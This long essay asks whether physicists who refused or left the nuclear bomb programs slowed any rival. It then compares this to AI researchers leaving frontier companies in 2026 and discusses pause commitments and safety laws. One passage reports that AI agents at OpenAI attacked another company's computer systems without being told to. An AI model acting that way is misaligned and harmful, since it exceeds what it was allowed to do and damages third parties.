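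Most specialists now reject the story of a deliberate refusal. Cassidy (1995), who presented excerpts from the Farm Hall recordings to American physicists, portrays Heisenberg in his biography as a man who wanted above all to protect German physics and his own place in it. Mark Walker reached broadly the same conclusion from the German records, and in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* he traces how the scientists later justified their work to other Germans and to foreign colleagues. In a review of that book, Reed (2025) agrees that the detained scientists began concocting the story at Farm Hall. Jungk later regretted spreading it and said he had admired the physicists too much.

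The claim that German physicists held back also depends on Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Heisenberg later said he had hoped that physicists on both sides might agree not to build the bomb. When Bohr read this version in Jungk's book, he drafted several letters to Heisenberg but never sent them. Bohr's family released them in 2002. Bohr remembered Heisenberg giving the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons, and giving no hint that its scientists were trying to prevent it. Both men were recalling a tense and guarded conversation many years later, so neither account settles what Heisenberg meant.

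### Why the German program failed

One popular explanation is that Heisenberg made a mistake about the critical mass. On August 6 he told Hahn that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. He reasoned that the reaction had to double about 80 times to split enough nuclei. A neutron travels about 6 centimeters before it splits another nucleus, and each new neutron sets off in a random direction. After 80 such steps, the typical distance from the starting point is

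√80 × 6 cm ≈ 54 cm.

A uranium sphere with that radius weighs about 12 tons. This is far more than a bomb needs, because a bomb can lose many of its neutrons and still work as long as the number inside keeps growing. Eight days later, in a lecture to his colleagues, Heisenberg used a better method and found a radius of 6.2 centimeters, which gives a mass of about 19 kilograms.

Rose thought the larger figure had misled Heisenberg throughout the war. Meyer and Schwarz reply that Heisenberg's 1939–40 report to the army already contained what he needed for a reasonable estimate, and that he used the cruder method only to explain the bomb to Hahn, a chemist. Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist who defends Heisenberg, agrees that Heisenberg never worked out a precise value during the war but attributes this to restraint, though a lack of interest could equally explain it. The error can't explain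 the army's decision, because the army's review of February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms. Rejecting graphite probably mattered little either, since German industry could not easily supply it in pure enough form.

Shortages and low priority explain more of the German project's failure to build a bomb than deliberate restraint does. Heisenberg had told the army in 1939 that a bomb would need almost pure uranium-235, and that producing it would take an enormous technical effort if it was possible at all. Popp and de Klerk note that he called this "great luck", which suggests relief, but he was right about the effort. In December 1941 the army decided to concentrate on weapons that would be useful within about nine months, and nobody could promise a bomb in that time. The army had so little interest in the work that in 1941 it drafted ten of the younger staff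 at the project's main institute as ordinary soldiers.

Albert Speer's meeting with the physicists in June 1942 is the best evidence for Powers's view. They told him that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. In his memoirs Speer recalled that they asked for so little money that he suggested they take more. A determined advocate of the bomb would have asked for a great deal. But the army had begun to withdraw six months earlier, and the physicists' estimate was reasonable. The Americans needed three more years from that point, with their industry intact and a budget hundreds of times larger. Reed also attributes Germany's failure to build a bomb to poor coordination, personal feuds, Allied attacks and the country's worsening position after the defeat at Stalingrad.

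Germany had also lost many of its best physicists before the war. By a common estimate, about a quarter of its physicists lost their posts after the Nazis took power in 1933, mainly because of laws against Jews. James Franck was exempt as a veteran of the First World War but resigned in protest. Most of the others were forced out, so they had not chosen to abstain. Their departure probably affected the race more than any refusal did, because many of them went on to work for the Allies. When the scientists at Farm Hall tried to guess who had built the bomb, they mentioned Franz Simon, among others. Simon was a German refugee who had worked on uranium enrichment in Oxford.

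Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, left Germany for the United States in early 1940. The army wanted the institute for its uranium project. According to The New York Review of Books, it gave Debye a choice between doing war work and leaving the country, while Popp and de Klerk write that he had to go because he refused to become a German citizen. His departure made no visible difference, because an army physicist, Kurt Diebner, took over the institute and Heisenberg was already supplying the theory.

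Germany lacked someone like Mark Oliphant or Vannevar Bush, who would stake his reputation on a crash program. Heisenberg could have tried to do this. Perhaps he kept quiet partly because he didn't want Hitler to have the bomb, but he also thought building one in wartime was impossible and had good reason to fear the consequences of failure. Even if he had pressed for a bomb, a government that needed tanks and aircraft immediately might have turned him down.

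Any restraint by the German physicists did not slow the Allies, who did not know about it. The American program grew fastest in the months when Germany was giving up on a bomb. Reed thinks that if Heisenberg had sent word through Bohr that Germany was not building one, the Allies would probably have taken it for disinformation and worked harder.

### Refusing to join the Allied project

On the Allied side, a few well-known physicists would not work on the bomb. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission after fleeing Berlin for Sweden, turned down an invitation to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, she said, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942. *Lise Meitner Quotes*, a Today in Science History page that cites Ruth Sime's biography, gives 1943, the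 more likely year because Los Alamos did not open until that spring.

Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* mentions that Max Born, who had moved from Göttingen to Edinburgh, also refused. Franco Rasetti, one of Enrico Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome, declined to join the British and Canadian project and later gave up physics for geology and botany. Isidor Rabi turned down a senior post at Los Alamos and kept working on radar, partly because he did not want three centuries of physics to end in a weapon of mass destruction, but he visited the laboratory regularly as a consultant.

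These refusals probably did the Allied project little harm. Meitner was a gifted experimenter, but by 1943 the project had plenty of people who could measure nuclear reactions, including her nephew, Otto Frisch. Born stayed out, but his knowledge of physics still reached the project through people he had trained. One of them, his assistant Klaus Fuchs, joined the project and became its most damaging spy.

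### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. At a dinner that March, he heard General Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. Conversations with Bohr added to his worries. When he learned at the end of the year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

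Rotblat did not leave immediately after Groves's remark at dinner shocked him. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that the size of the American effort had shown him almost at once that Germany was unlikely to succeed. But he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. He asked to leave within days of hearing the news about Germany, so that news seems to have mattered more to him than Groves's remark.

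Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and Groves did not want foreigners taking secrets home. In late 1944 a dispute over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris made the issue urgent, so it suited James Chadwick, the head of the British group, to remove anyone who was not British. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, also quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" of having Rotblat in Liverpool to revive the physics department and organize the data that British scientists were bringing home. Rotblat admitted that his own account left out personal elements that were not unimportant. His wife was trapped in Poland, where she died.

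This doesn't make his objection insincere, since someone can want to leave for moral reasons while his superiors are glad to see him go. But it makes the case a weaker example of a scientist depriving a program of something it needed.

Rotblat worked in the cyclotron group, part of a division of about 40 physicists, according to its leader, Robert Wilson (*A Reluctant Division Leader*). The division measured the first nuclear explosion less than seven months after Rotblat left. He may later have helped the British bomb program, since for several years he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on it.

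Rotblat's departure could have had more effect by prompting others to ask why they were still there, but security officers insisted that he tell nobody his reasons. They had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and they did not relent when he showed that much of it was invented. The official story was that he left because he was worried about his wife. He published his own explanation only in 1985.

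### Why almost everyone else stayed

Wilson had been a pacifist before the war, and in early 1945 he began to wonder why Los Alamos was still building a bomb. He put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled that Robert Oppenheimer had warned him he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held the meeting anyway. About twenty people came, and so did Oppenheimer, who dominated the discussion.

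Oppenheimer pointed out that delegates would meet in San Francisco in April to set up the United Nations, and that if the bomb stayed secret, they would design the peace without knowing it existed. The physicists already suspected that the military would hide the bomb after the war if nobody demonstrated it. They left the meeting agreeing that they should finish building it.

This was a safety argument for going faster, with the conference as the deadline. The conference opened on April 25 and ended on June 26, nearly three weeks before the first test. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter without knowing about the bomb, and the work went on. Wilson called the argument a rationalization. By then his division had taken on the measurements for the test, and he remembered everyone as "hysterically busy". That spring he watched a colleague nearly set off a deadly chain reaction while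 stacking uranium, because the man had not noticed that his neutron counter was off. Wilson complained all the way up to Oppenheimer but had to return to the test site. He later thought that if he had stayed to pursue the complaint, he might have saved the two men who died in such accidents.

Rotblat gave several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. His list leaves out people like Wilson, who had scruples but found a safety reason to continue.

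In a documentary released in 1981, Wilson said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated. He said people were not talking about leaving, and he knew of nobody who had left. Yet Rotblat had left Wilson's own group a few weeks before the meeting about the gadget. If Rotblat had been free to explain why, the people at the meeting would at least have had an example to discuss.

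If Los Alamos had also lost its few implosion experts that winter, it might not have finished the plutonium bomb before the war ended, though the uranium bomb would probably still have been ready by August. These experts were among the hardest people in the laboratory to replace, but they would have had to coordinate their departure, and there is no sign that any of them considered doing so.

### Kapitsa and Joliot-Curie

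Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two scientists on Stalin's bomb committee, asked to resign within three months of its creation. In letters to Stalin he complained that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the committee, was like a conductor who waved the baton but couldn't read the score. He also thought that copying the Americans was wasteful and that Soviet scientists should find a cheaper way of their own, but he did not tell Stalin that building a bomb was wrong.

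Stalin let Kapitsa leave the project in December. The following August Kapitsa also lost his institute, and he spent the next several years doing experiments at his country house. Igor Kurchatov was already leading the technical work, and the first Soviet test came less than four years after Kapitsa left. His exit may have sped up the program, because the first test would probably have come later if he had won the argument about copying the American design. Under a new director, his institute took on weapons work, including calculations for the hydrogen bomb by Lev Landau's group. Landau disliked the work and did it partly to protect himself. He stopped after Stalin died in 1953, too late to have much effect on the first Soviet thermonuclear tests.

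Frédéric Joliot-Curie had a much stronger position in France, as scientific head of its new Atomic Energy Commission from 1946. The commission started the first French reactor in December 1948. Joliot-Curie was also a communist and a leader of the international campaign to ban the bomb. In April 1950 he told a Communist Party congress that progressive scientists would never give any of their knowledge for a war against the Soviet Union. The government dismissed him later that month.

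France tested its first bomb in February 1960, almost ten years after Joliot-Curie's dismissal, but his absence explains little of the delay. In 1950 France had only tiny amounts of plutonium and was still rebuilding after the war. His successor as scientific head, the physicist Francis Perrin, was not keen on a bomb either. In 1952 the government paid for reactors that could produce plutonium in quantity, and engineers and officials who wanted a weapon gained influence. Ministers took the first secret steps toward one at the end of 1954. Joliot-Curie might have resisted these moves if he had stayed, but a government that wanted a bomb could still have replaced him.

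### The Göttingen Eighteen

On April 12, 1957, eighteen leading West German scientists published a statement refusing to take any part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. A week earlier Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. The scientists replied that each of these weapons could be as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. They thought a small country like West Germany would be safest if it renounced all nuclear weapons, though they wanted it to develop nuclear power.

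The signers included Hahn, Born, Heisenberg, Laue and Weizsäcker, the statement's main organizer. Six of the signers had been at Farm Hall. The statement was a clear refusal, made publicly and in advance, unlike anything they had said about the war. Most of the country's senior nuclear physicists had signed, so a weapons program would have had trouble finding other leaders.

But West Germany already had other reasons not to build a bomb. In 1954 it had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, in the agreements that let it rearm and join NATO. It relied on American protection, and by the end of the 1950s its forces were training to use American warheads that stayed in American custody. Its allies and the Soviet Union would have strongly opposed a German bomb. The government did explore ways around the promise. In 1957 and 1958 its defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, negotiated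 with France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons together, but Charles de Gaulle ended the plan after returning to power in June 1958. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

The scientists' refusal did not change the policy they were protesting. Adenauer invited several of them to Bonn, assured them that West Germany would not make its own weapons, and won an absolute majority in the election that September. The following March, parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry American warheads, despite large protests. The statement probably made a national program less attractive by showing that it would be unpopular and hard to staff. Nobody can say how large this effect was, because the government never asked these scientists to build a bomb. The statement also did not slow France, which went on to test its own bomb.

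### The missile-defense boycott

The largest organized refusal came from American universities in the 1980s. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His proposal led to a large research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university scientists and advertised their response as overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois answered with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money.

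The signers called the program "ill conceived and dangerous", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). They argued that university researchers who took part would lend it their institutions' good name just when it needed support in Congress. The signers wanted to persuade Congress and the public as well as withhold their labor. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that they could have quietly turned down the money if withholding their labor had been their only aim.

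The pledge spread quickly. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 members of the Illinois physics faculty had signed, according to Physics Today. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) put the number of campuses at more than 40, including 12 where most of the physics faculty had signed. At Princeton, 75 percent of the physicists and 60 percent of the mathematicians signed (NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). By October the total was nearly 7,000, according to a newspaper report quoted on a page about the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

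These numbers were high for university physics, but the program didn't depend on university physicists. Its recruiting drive drew about 3,000 inquiries from researchers. At Cornell itself, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in contracts. Simon Worden, an assistant to the program's director, told Physics Today that very little of the work was basic research and that only a small share of engineers and technical staff had signed. Most of the money went to companies and government laboratories, where pledging to refuse it could mean resigning. The Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran for the government, got about a quarter of its research funding from SDI in 1985, according to a letter in a student newspaper that Physics Today quoted. Critics at the laboratories therefore wrote a separate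 letter asking Congress to limit the program, without promising to refuse its money.

The program's budget kept growing through the boycott:

| Fiscal year | Approximate budget |
|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.4 billion |
| 1986 | $2.8 billion |
| 1987 | $3.2 billion |
| 1988 | $3.6 billion |
| 1989 | $3.7 billion |

Congress gave Reagan less than the roughly $3.7 billion he requested for 1986 and $4.8 billion for 1987. The pledge may have contributed to these cuts by showing how few physicists believed in the shield, but Congress was also worried about the deficit and the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The program also faced other scientific criticism at the time. In a random survey of 549 physicists, 54 percent called it a step in the wrong direction and 29 percent a step in the right one, although 77 percent favored basic laboratory research on missile defense. In 1987 an American Physical Society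 panel with access to secret data found that laser and particle-beam weapons needed a decade or more of further research. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, reported that this finding called plans for early deployment into question. In 1988, 57 percent of voting members of the American Mathematical Society backed a resolution not to support the program (Shulman, in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*).

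The panel's findings probably hurt the program more than the pledge did, because Congress learned from them that the weapons would not be ready, which was harder to dismiss as politics. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes how the organizers switched between scientific and political arguments. This helped them recruit colleagues with different views but let officials like Worden treat the signatures as a sign of "strong feelings".

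The United States never deployed Reagan's shield and closed the SDI office in 1993. Technical difficulty, cost and the collapse of the Soviet Union explain this better than a shortage of scientists. The Soviet Union didn't copy the boycott but continued its own research, and in 1987 it launched a large prototype space weapon, which failed to reach orbit. Soviet scientists had advised that cheap countermeasures would be a better answer than a matching shield, and Andrei Sakharov argued publicly that Moscow should stop making arms cuts depend on limits to SDI. In February 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. Doubts that the shield would work made this easier, but they did not depend on the pledge.

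### Did any abstention slow a rival?

There is no good evidence that any of these refusals slowed another country's program. Rivals usually didn't know about them. The Allies learned too late that Germany had given up, and Rotblat's reasons stayed private for forty years. Two of the refusals were public, but no rival was waiting for West Germany or American universities to stop before stopping its own work.

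Refusals had little effect at home once a government had committed itself to a crash program, because it could replace or dismiss objectors or give the work to people who had not objected. The wartime German physicists and the Göttingen Eighteen came closest to affecting their own countries' programs. Both groups included most of the people who could have led a bomb project, and neither government had committed itself to one and both had other reasons not to. In wartime Germany, the physicists' failure to push for a bomb may have been enough to prevent such a project. The émigrés changed the race more than any of the refusers did, but mostly by taking their skills to the other side.

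| Who stayed away or left | Share of the talent needed | Replaced? | What the program did | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German physicists said to have held back, 1939–45 | Most of the leading people still in Germany | No, but the government did not look for others | Stayed small and never built a bomb, mainly because of cost and low priority | The Allies raced ahead, unaware |
| Émigrés from Nazi Germany, from 1933 (mostly forced out) | Perhaps a quarter of German physicists | Only partly | Lost some of its best people | The Allies gained them |
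| Meitner and Born, early 1940s | Two eminent physicists among thousands of scientists | Others did similar work | No visible delay | No known response |
| Rotblat, December 1944 | One of about 40 physicists in his division | His division carried on | Tested a bomb less than seven months later | No known response |
| Kapitsa, December 1945 | One of two scientists on the governing committee | Kurchatov already led the work | Tested a bomb in August 1949 | No known response |
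| Joliot-Curie, dismissed April 1950 | Scientific head of the French program | Yes, by Perrin | Turned toward weapons and tested one in 1960 | No known response |
| Göttingen Eighteen, 1957 | Most of West Germany's senior nuclear physicists | Never tested | No national bomb, for several other reasons too | France continued |
| Missile-defense pledge, 1985–86 | Majorities in 59 physics departments, but few of the engineers | Yes, by companies, laboratories and other researchers | Budget grew, though less than Reagan wanted | The Soviet Union continued its own research |

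## The same dispute about AI companies

In 2026 researchers at AI companies face much the same choice that physicists faced about joining the nuclear programs, and they are arguing about it in public. The dispute centers on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because its leaders say they build AI partly to make it safer. Its founders quit OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to start it in 2021, according to PBS.

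### The case for taking part

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasoning in two essays. One of them, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), describes Anthropic's approach as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly fast. If careful people refuse, the essay argues, the world loses AI's benefits or authoritarian governments get it first. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety.

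Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top." He says Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy and adopts responsible practices that attract good researchers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. This is a specific claim about the direction of the race, but his evidence is his own account of Anthropic's recruiting.

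Amodei concedes that the strategy speeds up the whole field, though a leading company can also do more to move the others toward better practices. He still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

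OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly. In 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. OpenAI later became one of the rivals that Anthropic's founders hoped to improve on.

Some of the safety staff who stay at Anthropic are as worried as those who leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan (2026) reports both researchers' statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are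 'gambling with our lives'*. Others have joined knowing about the dispute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risks for a foundation, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

### The researchers who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

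Coxon described to Time an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues. They accepted that the race was happening and concluded that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Rotblat had described a similar attitude at Los Alamos, where most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Coxon's criticism was mainly about where the race was heading. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He had worked there for only four months, so his shares had not vested. He asked other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions", rather than simply telling them to quit, and thought agreements between American companies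 to slow down had become more feasible.

Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that assesses risks from AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks that even holding progress at its current pace would help and that the technical means are within reach, but that political will and legal cover are missing. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims. He doubts that political will can develop while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, so he went to work on independent checks.

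Benton's move is hard to classify as either joining or abstaining. He left a company that was in the race and began working on verification, which any agreement would need. Hans Bethe did comparable work in 1958 when he studied how to detect Soviet nuclear tests, though he did it as a government adviser.

### Bengio's letter

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, says there are "real reasons to continue" at the companies building the most capable models, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change. He does not condemn those who stay, and admits that he long played down the dangers of his own research because he loved the work.

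But he argues that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. Two weeks earlier he had told the United Nations that the race resulted from the companies' own choices, adding, "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He invites researchers to join efforts such as LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

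Bengio cites the failed Baruch Plan for international control as a warning, calling it "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first". The example supports his appeal to governments better than his appeal to researchers. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that the plan failed for several reasons, each probably sufficient on its own. Many scientists had already left Los Alamos by 1946, and their departure did nothing to bring the American and Soviet governments together.

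LawZero's main difficulty is that AI companies may build dangerous systems before it has a safe design that performs as well as theirs. Its public funding is also small compared with the $500 billion in computing deals that one critic attributes to Anthropic. But if the design works, the larger companies could adopt it even if LawZero doesn't win the race.

### The case against leaving

Three weeks after Bengio's letter, the writer Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* (2026), a long argument against the position that careful companies must stop on their own and careful employees must quit. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander agrees that a global pause offers the best chance of survival and that people should work for one, but he wants a backup plan in case governments don't agree to it.

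In Alexander's backup plan, the companies that take the danger seriously get as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes too powerful to control, they stop and use their joint lead to do safety research, both on very advanced AI and with its help. They continue only when a less careful rival is about to overtake them. Alexander calls this dangerous but can't think of a better plan for a world without a pause. The plan requires careful companies to be ahead, to have strong safety teams and to be willing to give up their lead. If careful people quit, the plan becomes less likely to work, and he thinks their leaving may barely raise the chance of a global pause.

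Whether this justifies staying depends on the size of the lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. In the race model, a lead that short allows very little caution unless the rival also considers a disaster worse than losing. There is some sign that OpenAI does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped together, they could use their joint lead over everyone else, which might be longer than a month, to be more cautious.

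Another argument for leaving is that good safety work hides a model's faults, so a company without it would alarm the public sooner. This is a poor reason to quit, because nobody can choose how harmful the next failure will be, and the company could hire less scrupulous people to make its models look safe.

The decision also depends on the job. A company that loses a pretraining researcher like Coxon loses someone who was making its models more capable, while a company that loses a safety researcher may build the same model with fewer precautions. Bengio's letter and the position Alexander attacks both treat these departures too much alike.

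In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances". This standard is useful for judging companies as well as individuals, and there is some evidence on whether they have met it.

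### Safety rules and promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies.

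Employees influenced at least one of these documents. Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams, recalls that an early draft of the Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew posed a critical risk. One senior executive wondered aloud whether OpenAI might want to release such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to do so unless the company could reduce the danger, and OpenAI added one. But the chief executive could still override the safety advisers. Saunders later resigned, and he says many or all of the people who spoke up have left too.

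Some of these ideas then became law:

| Date | Step | What it says about dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards are inadequate |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | OpenAI will not release high-risk models unless it reduces the risk |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies will not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below limits they set |
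| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers have similar duties |
| 2026 | Third version of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own |

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine those that don't.

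Careful companies deserve only part of the credit. The evaluators who later formed METR helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy, and the British and South Korean governments organized the Seoul commitments. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger law than California passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces this claim alongside criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who objected that Anthropic had since given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

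Requirements to disclose risks spread much further than promises to stop. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting that summer, treats the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment as a concession to competition. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI had loosened its own framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes suggest that a company can't easily promise to stop alone when its rivals are close behind.

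Employees have had more success asking for a joint slowdown. In July 2026, 1,224 people at the leading companies signed a letter calling for the ability to slow automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The atomic scientists' petitions of 1945 got no such response.

That summer, agents (AI systems that act on their own) at OpenAI had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, partly in response to the employees' letter. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention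 to the risk of extinction after Coxon resigned. Amodei called for a slowdown within days of the resignation. He attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, so Coxon may have affected the timing of his call more than his conclusion that a slowdown was needed.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access similar to employees', delayed its next large pretraining run, and moved many researchers to safety work. These steps require sacrifices from the company, and outsiders can partly check them. In November Amodei also proposed a law limiting the speed of AI development. It would bind competitors too, which would restore some of the force of the old promise.

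In the autumn, however, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing" that the July letter made popular. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press and say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Accounts of the dismissals differ, but staff who don't know what could get them fired are less likely to object.

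### Did careful companies speed up the race?

Nobody seems to have measured how much Anthropic shortened its rivals' release cycles. The best evidence comes from the launch of ChatGPT. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders heard that autumn that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and told their staff to launch one within weeks. ChatGPT came out in November. Google's management declared a "code red" in response, and Google released its own chatbot the following March, a week after Anthropic released Claude.

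If this account is right, Anthropic sped up the race with a product it was holding back. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot within months anyway, since it already had the technology and was preparing a stronger model. But OpenAI was also founded partly out of concern for safety, and ChatGPT pushed Google to hurry. The two companies together are therefore better evidence that safety-motivated developers speed up a race than Anthropic is alone.

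Safety research also helped make ChatGPT useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's judgments about which of two attempts was better. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Meanwhile, Google researchers had improved their models by training them on written instructions, without such judgments. Companies would therefore probably have made chatbots useful without the safety researchers, though perhaps somewhat later.

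A one-point-safe bomb was no more powerful than any other, but an AI model that follows instructions better is a better product. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for some safety work, and that work can bring in money for the next, more powerful model.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the technology, by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, and by helping Chinese companies, which can train their models on Claude's answers. He says the company was at first unsure whether to make AI more capable at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable. He is a well-placed witness, but this is his judgment rather than a measurement.

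The pace has increased. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Competition gives companies a reason to use AI this way, but nobody can tell from the speedup how much slower progress would have been with one fewer company.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

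People in the AI industry often compare themselves to the atomic scientists. Saunders used to imagine joining the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and hoped he would have resigned, as Rotblat did. Vendrov, who once worked at Anthropic, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) that nobody can understand the company without imagining the physicists at Los Alamos after the first test.

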